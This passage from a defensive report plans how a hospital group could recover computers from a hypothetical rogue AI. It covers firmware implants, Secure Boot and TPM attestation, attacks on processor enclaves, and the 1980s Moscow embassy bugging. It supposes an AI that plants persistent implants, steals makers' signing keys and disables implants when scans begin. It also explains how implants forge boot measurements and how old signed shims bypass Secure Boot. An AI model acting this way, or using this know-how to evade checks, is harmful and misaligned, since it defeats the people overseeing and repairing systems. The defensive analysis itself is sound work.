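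1. One tool copied the contents of the flash chip to a file.
2. Another tool added a malicious module to the copy and wrote it back. The chipset can block such writes, but some manufacturers had left the protection off. On some older machines, the lock only closed again after software had opened it, so the tool kept reopening it while writing.
3. Each time the computer started, the module put two files on the Windows disk. It also changed one letter in the name of the disk-checking program that Windows runs at startup, so that Windows ran the attackers' program instead.
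4. That program installed the spying software and changed the letter back.

ESET confirmed the firmware implant on at least one machine. Sednit had been using its doctored copies of LoJack since at least early 2017, more than a year before ESET found the implant.

Kaspersky later reported three more implants in flash chips. *MosaicRegressor*, published in 2020, describes one that was on two computers in 2019. The implant's developers had adapted code leaked from the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2015, and they designed it to put its malware back on the disk if anyone deleted it. MoonBounce, which Kaspersky detected on a single machine in spring 2021, was harder to spot because it altered an existing firmware module, whereas earlier implants had added one, and because its infection chain ran entirely in memory and left no files on the disk. The attackers had been running related servers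 since at least March 2020.

CosmicStrand is older than any of these three flash-chip implants. According to Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, attackers were using an early version by the end of 2016. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 described that version in 2017, but a newer one, active in 2020, went unreported until 2022. The known victims were private individuals with Gigabyte or ASUS motherboards, and Qihoo suggested that one may have bought an infected board second-hand. Kaspersky could not establish how the attackers had infected the firmware in any of its three cases.

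These small numbers may partly reflect how few people were looking, since Kaspersky's products had no firmware scanner until 2019. But the work of adapting an implant to different machines must have limited attackers too. ESET found that LoJax's writing tool was tailored to one firmware image and could not easily be reused on other machines. An AI that could adapt an implant to hundreds of motherboards would remove much of that obstacle, though nobody has documented one doing so.

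### The position in 2025 and 2026

The newest named implant, BlackX, starts from the disk. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) says it resembles BlackLotus, which criminals advertised in 2022. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), attackers used BlackX in early 2026 against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky suspects APT41, the Chinese group it also links to MoonBounce.

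BlackX puts files in the boot partition, and formatting the disk removes them. But it also adds the attackers' key to the keys the computer accepts for startup programs. PCs store these keys in the motherboard's flash chip, so wiping only the disk leaves the attackers' key in place.

Binarly, a company whose business is finding firmware flaws, collected 80,000 UEFI images from every major manufacturer over more than ten years. Matrosov and Pagani report that 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity flaw, although the average number per image is falling. About a quarter of the devices had received no new firmware in two years. Not every serious flaw lets an attacker rewrite the flash chip, so the share of machines open to an implant like LoJax is probably below 98%.

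Supermicro's server management controllers had a similar flaw in how they checked new firmware, which the company first tried to fix in January 2025. Each firmware file contained a map of its own regions, including which ones the signature covered, and the controller relied on that map. An attacker could move the signed regions elsewhere in the file, adjust the map, and put malicious code where the controller would run it. The security firm Binarly bypassed the first fix and then a second one issued that September. Fixes released in January 2026 stop the known attacks, but Supermicro kept the same signing keys. Old vulnerable versions therefore still have valid signatures, and only other changes prevent an attacker from reinstalling them. Researchers demonstrated these attacks, and Binarly does not report that criminals or spies used them.

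AI models can now find firmware flaws that people have missed for years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware on. Google's Gemini models found it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September, working from the code alone. The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network. An attacker who can reach such a machine as it starts can crash it, or take control of it if they know its exact firmware version. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

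This complicates recovery because technicians commonly reinstall many servers at once by starting them over the network. If the hospital group did this while one compromised machine remained on the network, that machine could attack the others during reinstallation.

### Cleaning the chips from outside

To avoid relying on suspect firmware, a technician can switch the machine off and work on its chips directly:

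1. Remove all power, including any battery. On a server that is switched off but still plugged in, the management controller keeps running.
2. Clip an *external programmer* onto the flash chip. This is a small device that reads and writes the chip under the control of another computer, which must be clean. Read the whole chip twice and check that the copies match, since a loose clip causes errors.
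3. Compare the copy with a reference image for the same model and firmware version. The hashes of the whole chip will differ even on a clean machine, because the chip also stores serial numbers and settings. The technician has to compare the code separately and account for everything else.
4. Write the reference image to the chip, keeping only data that belongs to that machine, such as its serial number and network address. Reset the startup keys and read the chip again to check the result.
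5. Do the same for the management controller and every other controller with a chip that the programmer can reach. Replace the disks and any cards that it can't reach.
6. Restore power only after treating every part, then install the operating system from clean media.

An implant in the firmware can't interfere with the reading in step 2, because no processor is running it. But the method assumes that the flash chip and other hardware are genuine, an assumption that later sections discuss.

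### Where this breaks down

The reference image usually comes from the manufacturer. If the AI has been inside the manufacturer's network, the official file may contain an implant and still have a valid signature, as the Orion update did. An image the hospital read from the chip when the machine was new would be safer. Comparing machines of the same model helps only if some of them don't have the implant.

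Even an authentic image may restore the flaw that let the attacker in, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its package server. If the manufacturer has released a fixed version, the technician should install it before reconnecting the machine.

Disk firmware is harder to check, because a drive keeps some of it in a reserved area of the disk that a technician can normally read only through the suspect controller. Threatpost quoted Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky as saying that the Equation Group's method of infecting drive firmware had "the ultimate resilience to removal". Replacing the drive still works if the new one is clean. Some other controllers keep their firmware inside the chip, where a clip can't reach it. The Management Engine's region is readable from outside, but Intel doesn't publish its source code, so a match with Intel's image shows only that the region contains what Intel shipped.

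A part that the technician misses can also reinfect the others. On many servers, the management controller can write to the motherboard's flash chip, so an implant in the controller could undo the cleaning once power returns. For the same reason, Gligor and Woo's protocol has every device run its test at the same time. When a reader asked Kaspersky for a permanent cure for CosmicStrand, its staff replied that no method was completely safe, though they thought it unlikely that another motherboard would be infected.

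### The labour for 10,000 machines

No public record gives the hours that such a clean-up takes, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose that an organisation has 9,000 PCs and 1,000 servers, and that:

- a PC takes an hour and a server three hours;
- 500 PCs have a chip that a clip can't grip, and removing it from the board adds three hours;
- the fleet includes 100 models, and a specialist needs 20 hours to obtain and check the reference for each;
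- technicians cost $75 an hour and specialists $200;
- new disks cost $100 for a PC, and new disks and network cards cost $2,000 for a server;
- a new PC costs $1,000 and takes half an hour to set up, while a new server costs $10,000 and takes three hours.

| | Rewriting the chips | Replacing the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians' time | 13,500 hours, $1.0 million | 7,500 hours, $0.6 million |
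| Specialists' time | 2,000 hours, $0.4 million | None |
| Parts or machines | $2.9 million | $19.0 million |
| Total | $4.3 million | $19.6 million |

Fifty technicians, each spending six hours a day on this work, would need 45 working days to rewrite the chips. They would need 25 days to set up 10,000 new machines, plus however long the manufacturer took to deliver them.

Mark Lechtik, who investigated MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce, is much more pessimistic. In README's *Deep-rooted firmware cyberthreats put defenders in a bind*, he says that responding to a UEFI incident can cost as much as replacing every machine on the network, or more. He may well be right for office PCs. On the assumptions above, rewriting a PC's chips stops being cheaper than replacing the PC after about 11 extra hours of work. An unfamiliar model could easily add that much, since nearly every device installs firmware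 differently. Servers cost more to replace, so rewriting their chips can take longer and still be cheaper. Neither total includes the cost of downtime.

The hospital group could start with its servers, its administrators' PCs and any machine whose records look suspicious. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), part of a public catalogue of attack methods, recommends looking for firmware writes that don't match a manufacturer's update. It also covers routers and firewalls, which the estimate leaves out. Records of firmware writes can help the group decide which machines to handle first, but not which ones to skip.

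### What open firmware offers

coreboot is an open-source replacement for a manufacturer's UEFI firmware. It does the minimum needed to get the hardware working, then starts another program of the owner's choice, such as a small Linux system.

The main advantage of coreboot for recovery is that owners can build their own reference image. It supports reproducible builds, so others can confirm the image independently. If owners use a compiler from a bootstrap chain, no part they compile themselves would depend on the manufacturer's build server. They can also leave out features they don't need, including network startup, and fix a flaw without waiting for the manufacturer. OpenBMC, another open-source project, provides similar firmware for management controllers.

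coreboot only works on motherboards to which somebody has adapted it, mainly those in Chromebooks and a small selection of other laptops, desktops and servers. On recent Intel machines it still needs a closed program from Intel to set up the memory, as well as the Management Engine's software. Many PCs can't run it at all because the manufacturer has locked the processor to firmware signed with its own key. The same kind of lock, properly configured, would have stopped a machine infected with LoJax from starting, according to ESET.

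Open firmware also needs maintainers. The Hacker News reports that the part of EDK II with the 18-year-old flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

Most of the hospital group's four thousand PCs probably can't run coreboot. The group could still buy a few dozen machines that can, build their firmware itself, and use them offline to store the reference images and control the flash programmers.

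## Checking the boot process with security chips, and trusting their makers

Opening four thousand PCs to read their flash chips is slow, so the hospital group would much rather have the machines report what they ran at startup. Most PCs have two mechanisms that seem to help. *Secure Boot* lets the firmware run a startup program only if an approved signer has signed it or the program itself is on an approved list. *Measured boot* records a hash of each program as the computer starts, but doesn't block any of them. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns that some administrators wrongly assume Secure Boot must be on because they use measured boot.

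### Who decides what may start

Before running a startup program, the UEFI firmware checks it against a forbidden list and an allowed list. Each can contain hashes of particular programs and *certificates*, which are files that identify a signer by its public key. Two further stores determine who may change the lists:

| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Programs and signers to refuse | Holders of a key exchange key or the platform key |
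| Allowed list (DB) | Programs and signers to accept | Holders of a key exchange key or the platform key |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Usually Microsoft's and the computer maker's | The holder of the platform key |
| Platform key (PK) | One key, usually the computer maker's | Its holder, or somebody at the machine's setup menu |

The forbidden list takes priority over the allowed list, and the firmware refuses a program that matches neither. However, in fast startup modes the firmware may skip the check for programs that it runs often or that haven't changed.

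In practice Microsoft makes most of the decisions about which boot programs PCs accept. Nearly every PC accepts its certificates, one for Windows and another for other companies' boot programs. Linux projects update their boot programs too often to send each version to Microsoft, so they ask it to sign a *shim*, a small program that contains the project's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim, which then uses that certificate to check the project's other boot programs.

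### A record that later programs cannot erase

Measured boot uses a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip that may also be built into the processor. It contains between 8 and 24 registers, each big enough for one hash. No program can write a value of its choice into the registers used for startup. It can only *extend* them, by a rule that Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, sets out and that for startup programs amounts to:

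new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each program measures the next one and extends a register before starting it. Here are three steps, using a single register and invented four-digit hashes (real ones usually have 64 digits):

| Step | Clean machine | Machine with an altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 0000 | 0000 |
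| 1. Firmware (hash a3f1) | hash(0000 ‖ a3f1) = 7c20 | hash(0000 ‖ a3f1) = 7c20 |
| 2. Boot loader (hash 51be, or 9d07 if altered) | hash(7c20 ‖ 51be) = e894 | hash(7c20 ‖ 9d07) = 1b6f |
| 3. Kernel (hash c44a) | hash(e894 ‖ c44a) = 3d52 | hash(1b6f ‖ c44a) = f0a8 |

By the time the altered boot loader runs, the register already contains 1b6f. The boot loader measures the kernel, so it can report any hash for step 3. But to hide itself, it would need a value *x* for which hash(1b6f ‖ *x*) = 3d52. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of working. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that a program can't remove an entry either, because the hash works only one way. Restarting the computer clears the register, but then the firmware measures the boot loader again.

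The order of the programs matters too. The same two programs in reverse order would produce a different final value.

### How another computer checks the record

A compromised PC could display any register values on its own screen, so another computer has to do the checking. This is *attestation*, in which a device sends a signed report of the software it is running. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, a guide for routers and other network equipment, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

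1. The checker sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with an attestation key that never leaves the chip.
3. The device returns this report with a log of the programs it measured and their hashes.
4. The checker verifies the signature and the random number. A wrong number may mean that the device has sent an old report.
5. The checker repeats the hash calculation from the log. If the result doesn't match the signed values, somebody may have altered the log.
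6. The checker compares the hashes in the log with *reference values*, the hashes it expects from approved software.

The log itself needs no signature, because step 5 would expose a change to it.

The device's manufacturer usually vouches for the attestation key and supplies the reference values. The owner decides which of those values to accept. The checker must also know which chip belongs to which device, or a compromised router could forward the request to a healthy router and return the healthy router's report.

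*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, suggests that a healthcare system could refuse to send patient records to a computer that isn't known to be in a good state. The hospital group could set up its records server this way once it has rebuilt the checker, since a compromised checker could approve every machine.

A good report from the security chip describes only how the machine started. If an attacker breaks into a running program an hour later, the startup measurements stay the same. A machine can also measure its operating system's files as it runs, but this may produce thousands of entries in no fixed order, so the checker has to assess each one.

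### If the attacker has a maker's key

If the AI has copied a signing key from a manufacturer's network, and the key belongs to a signer on the allowed list, the AI can sign its own boot program and Secure Boot will run it. Measured boot still records an unfamiliar hash, which should alert the checker. But if the AI can also sign reference values in the manufacturer's name, the checker may accept that hash.

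A stolen platform key is worse for Secure Boot, because its holder can change everything in the first table. Manufacturers may use the same platform key for every computer of a model, or for all their models. The NSA says that especially sensitive machines can each have their own platform key, but that changing the key exchange keys then takes more work.

Manufacturers have already shipped computers with a test key as the platform key, in a case known as PKfail that became public in 2024. Matrosov and Pagani report that the private half of one such key had been publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub for six months. An attacker who found it could have made changes that the firmware would accept as the manufacturer's own.

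For attestation, the most damaging key an attacker could steal is the one a TPM maker uses to certify its chips. The attacker could then have an ordinary program pose as a genuine chip and sign any report they wanted. A checker that accepts any chip from that maker could not tell the program from a real chip.

### Signed programs with old flaws

In 2023, BlackLotus, a startup implant for Windows PCs, became the best-known example of an attack on Secure Boot that needs no stolen key. It exploited a flaw in a Microsoft-signed boot program to turn off enforcement from the boot loader onward, while the computer still reported that Secure Boot was on. The implant then added its own values to the stored settings so that later startups would accept its programs.

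On many machines, the forbidden list had too little room for the hashes needed to block all the flawed boot programs. Firmware typically reserves 32 kilobytes for the list, and the entries for a single incident in 2020 had taken up about 10 of those. Microsoft and the Linux developers therefore introduced version numbers, so that one entry can block a flawed version and all earlier ones.

Very old programs don't check those numbers. In July 2026 ESET described 11 forgotten shims, signed by Microsoft, that attackers could use to get around Secure Boot on most UEFI machines. They came from several Linux versions, PC diagnostic tools and the software that Finland uses for its school-leaving exams. A target doesn't need any of these installed, since attackers can bring their own copy.

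With the shim from Oracle Linux, for example, an attacker needs little skill to load an unsigned kernel. The shim accepts a boot loader from an old installation disc, and that boot loader has a command that loads unsigned code. The attacker copies both programs to the boot partition, adds the kernel and runs the command.

ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft put them on the forbidden list on June 9. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, attributes the problem partly to companies that never updated their own versions of the shim. The certificate behind the signatures expired on June 27, 2026, during a wider replacement of Secure Boot certificates, but its expiry wouldn't have blocked the shims because firmware ignores the expiry date.

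More such programs probably exist. Public records of shim approvals begin only in 2017, and ESET says nobody can reliably count the older ones. Other signed tools have had similar flaws. In a security notice by Sarvepalli (2026), the motherboard maker Gigabyte says it will withdraw a firmware tool whose options let users bypass Secure Boot. Criminals have also used this kind of flaw in HybridPetya, malware that bypasses Secure Boot on outdated machines.

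Measured boot handles old signed programs better. If a Windows PC in the hospital starts through a Finnish exam shim, the shim's hash goes into the log, and a checker that accepts only the hospital's own boot programs should reject it, whether or not it is signed.

### If the first code is altered

Firmware implants such as LoJax and MoonBounce are harder to catch because Secure Boot is itself part of the firmware, so an implant that runs early enough can skip the checks. Measured boot has a similar weakness, because a TPM records whatever hashes other software sends it without examining the programs itself.

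In the example above, an implant in the first code to run could send a3f1, the hash of the clean firmware, in place of its own. It could then have the later stages send 51be and c44a. The register would end at 3d52, the TPM would sign an accurate report of that value, and the checker would approve the machine.

Fedorkow and colleagues say that everyone must assume the first measurement is correct, and that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee it. Locking the processor to firmware signed by the manufacturer is an improvement, but it requires trusting the processor and the manufacturer's key.

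After a break-in, a failed attestation is thus more informative than a successful one. A failure gives the hospital a reason to take the machine out of service, but the hospital still needs to read the flash chip from outside if the machine passes.

### Attacks on the processor's protected areas

Many server processors can also run programs in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment* or *enclave*, which keeps its memory encrypted and separate even from the operating system. The processor can sign a report of what is running there. A hospital that rents cloud servers might use these reports to check the servers without relying on the cloud company.

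Researchers broke several of these systems in 2025 by tampering with the memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a three-minute attack in which the attacker fits a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker must also have taken over the operating system's kernel. The device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

The device reads encrypted data as it travels to and from memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the attack targets data with few possible values, which lets the attacker build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the originals. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys this way, including some from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They could also use stolen keys to run AI work on Nvidia chips without the protection a customer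 would expect.

An earlier attack, Battering RAM, worked on servers with the previous generation of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes how the researchers recorded the encrypted hash of a legitimate virtual machine during startup, then replayed that hash while starting a virtual machine with a back door. The AMD processor attested that the machine with the back door was genuine. Another attack, described in Wilke's doctoral thesis, needed only brief access to the memory modules, after which software alone could forge AMD's reports. Intel's processors check for this trick at startup.

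An AI on the network can't fit a device into a memory slot, so these attacks are less worrying for a server in the hospital's own locked room. A server's location matters more than the word "attestation" suggests, as the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out about cloud servers. But one accomplice with one server could be enough to obtain a key. If the hospital's checker accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, the AI could then use that key to forge reports for a machine the hospital has never owned.

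An attacker can exploit some weaknesses without an accomplice. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on *microcode*, the updatable instructions inside the processor. This let an attacker with administrator access load malicious microcode, which an AI could plausibly do remotely.

### Chips with published designs

Most makers keep the designs of their security chips secret, so customers can't check them for mistakes or back doors. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, is a security chip with a published circuit design and firmware. The chipmaker Nuvoton began producing it in 2025, with Chromebooks as the first intended use. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a small circuit that chipmakers build into server processors and AI chips so that the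 first measurement takes place inside the chip.

Publishing the design helps in the same way as publishing source code, and has the same limit. Reviewers can find flaws in the design, but they can't tell from it whether the factory built the chip to match (a later section covers chip inspection). Somebody, usually the manufacturer, also has to load the first keys and certificates. The hospital's existing office PCs almost certainly contain neither design, so publication is a reason to choose certain replacements but doesn't help the hospital check the machines it has.

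### Two chips that must agree

A checker could require good reports from two chips by different makers before it accepts a machine. A back door in one chip, or a key stolen from one maker, would then not be enough to get a compromised machine accepted.

This only works if the chips get their information separately. If the same firmware sends hashes to both chips, an implant in that firmware can send both the same false hashes. The second chip would need to read the flash chip itself before the processor starts. The checker also needs proof that both chips are in the same machine. Then the hospital would be trusting that no attacker had compromised both makers, which seems much safer than trusting either one alone. But an AI that has spent months inside the chip industry might have compromised both.

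### Keys that the owner enrols

The hospital can also replace the makers' keys with its own. For Secure Boot, it would install its own platform key and reduce the allowed list to the programs it uses. Most of its PCs run only Windows, so it could remove Microsoft's certificate for other companies' programs. That would block the 11 forgotten shims and any undiscovered ones signed with the same certificate.

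One difficulty is that the old certificate also covers the firmware on some add-in cards. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that the new certificates separate the two uses, so a PC can accept the cards without accepting other companies' boot loaders. Linux servers are harder to handle because they normally need a shim. Putting the hospital's keys in the shim's own list gives weaker protection because shims older than version 0.9 ignore that list's record of cancelled keys. Attackers also tend to add their own keys there, and anyone who inspects only the four stores in the first table would miss them.

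The hospital can give each device its own attestation key. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that owners who don't want to rely on the manufacturer's keys do this in a secure location, after inspecting the device. The checker then accepts only devices on the hospital's list, so an attacker could no longer pass the check with a key from somebody else's server or a stolen certification key. The hospital still has to trust the chip to keep the new key secret, and it has to protect its signing keys at least as well as Microsoft protects its own.

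All this takes labour, and setting up keys by hand may mean visiting every machine. The best time to do this is while a technician has the machine open to rewrite its flash chip. The technician should rewrite the chip first, then enrol the keys and record the reference values. Otherwise, the hospital could record the implant's measurements as the expected values.

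## The bugged typewriters and embassy building in Moscow

Reading a chip or recording a measurement helps only if the hospital has something clean to compare the result with. The US government had this problem twice in Moscow in the 1980s, first with the office equipment in its embassy and then with a new embassy building. Officials concluded they couldn't trust any of the equipment or any part of the building. They replaced most of the equipment within months, but the building took nearly 15 years.

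### A warning from another embassy

In August 1983 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, learned that an allied country had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), the agency's history of the case, NSA analysts found that people without technical training could install the bug quickly, and that only the best-trained technicians were likely to find it by taking the equipment apart. The components must have required a large, modern industry to make, so the analysts assumed that more bugs existed and that the US embassy in Moscow was a likely target.

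Nobody had yet found a bug in the embassy's office equipment, but the NSA proposed to replace all of it: teletypes, printers, computers, copiers, cipher machines and almost anything else that plugged into a wall. The agency would examine the old equipment in the United States, where it could search more thoroughly and without Soviet interference. Soviet agents had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs. President Reagan approved the plan, called Project Gunman, in February 1984.

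Very few people knew about the plan. Ambassador Arthur Hartman learned of it from a handwritten note that NSA staff delivered when they reached Moscow, so no message about it had to pass through the embassy's suspect machines. Hartman told the embassy's employees that they were getting a communications upgrade, and they were pleased because it cost them nothing.

### Ten tons in, eleven tons out

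The NSA's head of communications security gave his staff 100 days to make the swap. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams of its equipment often didn't match what the manufacturers had delivered. Typewriters were the biggest problem. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics, but the factory in Kentucky had sold most of its stock and the NSA could get only 50, which it put in the most sensitive offices.

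Before shipping the replacements, staff X-rayed each one, took it apart and recorded anything unusual, so they could later tell whether anyone had altered it. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviets couldn't copy. The staples on the crates also had microscopic markings.

About ten tons of equipment left for Moscow in May 1984. Large deliveries were normal in spring because the embassy's outdoor hoist froze every winter. After the first day the Soviets cut the power to the elevator for maintenance, so the team carried most of the equipment by hand. They packed each old machine in the box that had held its replacement and sent about 11 tons back to NSA headquarters in Maryland. The embassy kept working throughout, and as far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with the shipments in either direction.

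### An extra coil

About 25 people searched the old equipment. They began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. They X-rayed each item and compared the picture with a known standard. On the evening of July 23, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the rest of the machine and found circuits hidden inside a metal bar that ran along its length.

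The next morning his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could account for extra circuits. The location persuaded them that it was a bug, because there was no obvious reason for so many circuits to be inside a metal bar.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. The NSA then taught other agencies what to look for, and inspectors found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the US consulate in Leningrad. The seven in Moscow were presumably among the typewriters the NSA had been unable to replace. In The Foreign Service Journal (2024), a retired security officer recalls that the Soviets couldn't control where a typewriter would end up in the building, so they bugged as many as they could.

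A Selectric prints with a ball that has all the characters on its surface. Metal arms turn and tilt the ball, and each character requires a different combination of movements. The bug worked as follows:

1. The Soviets replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip.
2. When a typist pressed a key, sensors in the metal bar detected how the magnets moved.
3. The circuits converted the movements into a four-bit code and stored up to eight characters.
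4. When the store was full, the bug sent its contents to a nearby listening post in a short burst of radio.

Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the characters on the ball, so the listeners had to work out some letters from probability. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball didn't move for them.

### Eight years of inspections

The first of these typewriters went to Moscow in October 1976. Soviet agents most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the machines, and a skilled technician would have needed only half an hour for each.

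American inspectors visited the embassy during the next eight years but missed the bugs. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't register such short bursts, which the Soviets also hid among their television signals. The Soviets could also turn the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were in the area. An AI that notices a scan starting could similarly turn off an implant.

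The inspectors nearly discovered the bugs in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney and a technician examined the typewriters. He assumed that any bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the motor and a few electrical parts. At the time, the bugs ran on batteries. The Soviets later began using a version that did draw power from the typewriter, and its modified power switch led to its discovery in 1984.

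Luck played some part in Gunman's success. The technician who found the bug said he could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays. Nobody knows what the Soviets learned from the typewriters. The FBI tried to find out who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

The new equipment soon came under suspicion. In March 1987 a Marine guard confessed to helping Soviet agents enter secure areas of the embassy, though he later retracted the confession. According to the U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011), the embassy stopped handling classified communications and sent 120 crates of equipment home for inspection. It didn't resume classified communications until April 1988.

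### Bugs in the concrete

The new embassy building was a much harder problem than the typewriters because nobody could ship it away for inspection. Under a 1972 agreement, Soviet builders built the structure with Soviet materials. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) says that they cast parts of it elsewhere with no American supervision. On site, 20 to 30 US Navy personnel watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers. For their own new embassy in Washington, the Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site and had about 30 people watching 100 workers.

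In 1980, soon after construction began, a KGB defector warned the Americans that the agency would put listening devices in the building's concrete and steel. In his speech *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990), Hyde, a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee, blames the failure to act partly on the intelligence agencies' confidence that they could find and disarm any bug. Construction continued until August 1985, when the Americans locked the Soviet workers out. The building was then about 65% complete, according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's auditors.

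The Soviets had altered steel reinforcing bars to act as antennas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) adds that they had hidden bugs where steel beams met and thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors.

Finding some of the bugs did little to reassure anyone that there were no more. In a second speech, *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990) pointed out that the KGB liked to install several independent systems, and that an eavesdropper might be wise to let inspectors find a few bugs so that they would think they had found them all. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who led one of the official reviews, testified in 1987 that the Americans did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. They therefore couldn't say what an undiscovered bug would look like. The search was also damaging the building, and engineers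 had begun to worry about its structure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that "a significant level of doubt will always exist" and recommended demolishing the building.

In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugging. Strauss replied that if he tried to use the building, people would think the KGB had disclosed three-quarters of the bugs and kept back the rest. Similarly, a list of implants supplied by a captured AI could help defenders find some of them, but nobody could confirm that the list was complete.

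### New floors on a bugged building

Officials and members of Congress argued for years about four main options. The cleaning estimate below comes from a presidential advisory board in 1987, and the others are figures that Hyde gave in 1990:

| Option | Estimated cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bugs | $80 million | Nobody could show that none remained |
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | The lower floors would still contain bugs |
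| Demolish everything above the foundation and rebuild | $270 million | The cost, and possible bugs in the foundation |
| Finish the building for unclassified use and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The annex would need more land and years of negotiation |

Talking points prepared for the CIA's director, in CIA's *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987), said the building should be replaced completely if time and money were no constraint. Reagan chose demolition in 1988. His successor's administration reconsidered more than once, and Congress wouldn't pay for a full rebuild. In the end, the State Department settled for replacing the upper part.

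Contractors took the eight-storey building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Shielding separated the secure floors from those below. The design and construction firms had Top Secret clearance. The Seattle Times' *Behind The Veil, New U.S. Embassy Rises In Moscow* (1997) reported that US security agencies had cleared every worker, and that the materials came from America and entered Russia from Finland under armed guard.

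Demolition started in January 1997, and the building was ready for use in May 2000, more than 20 years after construction began. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at over $370 million.

The lower floors never became trustworthy, so the embassy used them for public business and other less sensitive work. This was a reasonable compromise, similar to the US courts' decision to keep only their most sensitive documents on paper. But Hyde had warned that unclassified conversations are useful to spies too, because they reveal schedules, quarrels and people who might be open to recruitment. He also doubted that employees could go all day without mentioning secrets outside the secure rooms.

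### Replace first, then look

Gunman went better than the search of the building largely because the NSA replaced the equipment before analysing it. The most sensitive offices had new machines in use before anyone knew whether the old ones contained bugs, so analysts could take the old machines apart without stopping the embassy's work. Inspectors spent years looking for bugs in the building while nobody could use it.

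The hospital group could follow the NSA's example when replacing its servers and administrators' PCs. It would plan the swap on paper and in person, because an AI with access to the group's email could otherwise prepare for it. It might describe the work to staff as a routine upgrade, as Hartman did. Technicians would install machines that the AI had never reached, move the old ones to another site without switching them on, and compare their chips with those of an untouched machine of the same model. They would also record the state of each replacement before anyone used it, to make the next inspection easier.

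### Where the comparison fails

The NSA couldn't find 250 replacement typewriters for a single embassy. Its search for bugs used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film at a time when Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. If an AI had compromised millions of computers, their owners would all want replacements at once, and there wouldn't be nearly enough specialists to examine the old machines.

The NSA also had a clean country to ship from. It could buy typewriters in Kentucky and test them in Maryland, out of reach of Soviet customs officers. An AI on the internet doesn't have to wait for a machine to cross a border, and might reach the factory, the delivery company's records or the laboratory that examines the machines. Even the X-rays would be less reliable, because modern X-ray equipment normally uses a computer to produce the picture, whereas the NSA used film. Machines stored since before the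 attack may be the closest substitute for a clean country.

The typewriter bugs were also big enough to see on an ordinary X-ray, which can show a coil or an extra screw but not a few altered transistors among billions (a later section covers how to image chips). Software implants have no visible parts, but they are easier to find in one respect, because a clean computer can compare two files bit for bit without getting tired and missing a difference, as a technician might.

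Finally, because the bugs in Moscow could only listen, the Americans could put secure floors on top of a compromised building and rely on shielding to keep sound and signals in. No such shielding protects a clean operating system from compromised firmware beneath it, so the hospital would have to deal with the firmware first.

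## Computers made from hardware that can be inspected

Clean firmware won't protect the hospital group if the processor that runs it contains a *hardware trojan*, an implant in the chip's own circuitry. The AI couldn't have added one to the group's existing PCs over the network. Replacement PCs are a greater worry because the AI may also have compromised a company that designs, makes or ships chips.

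### Where an attacker can alter a chip

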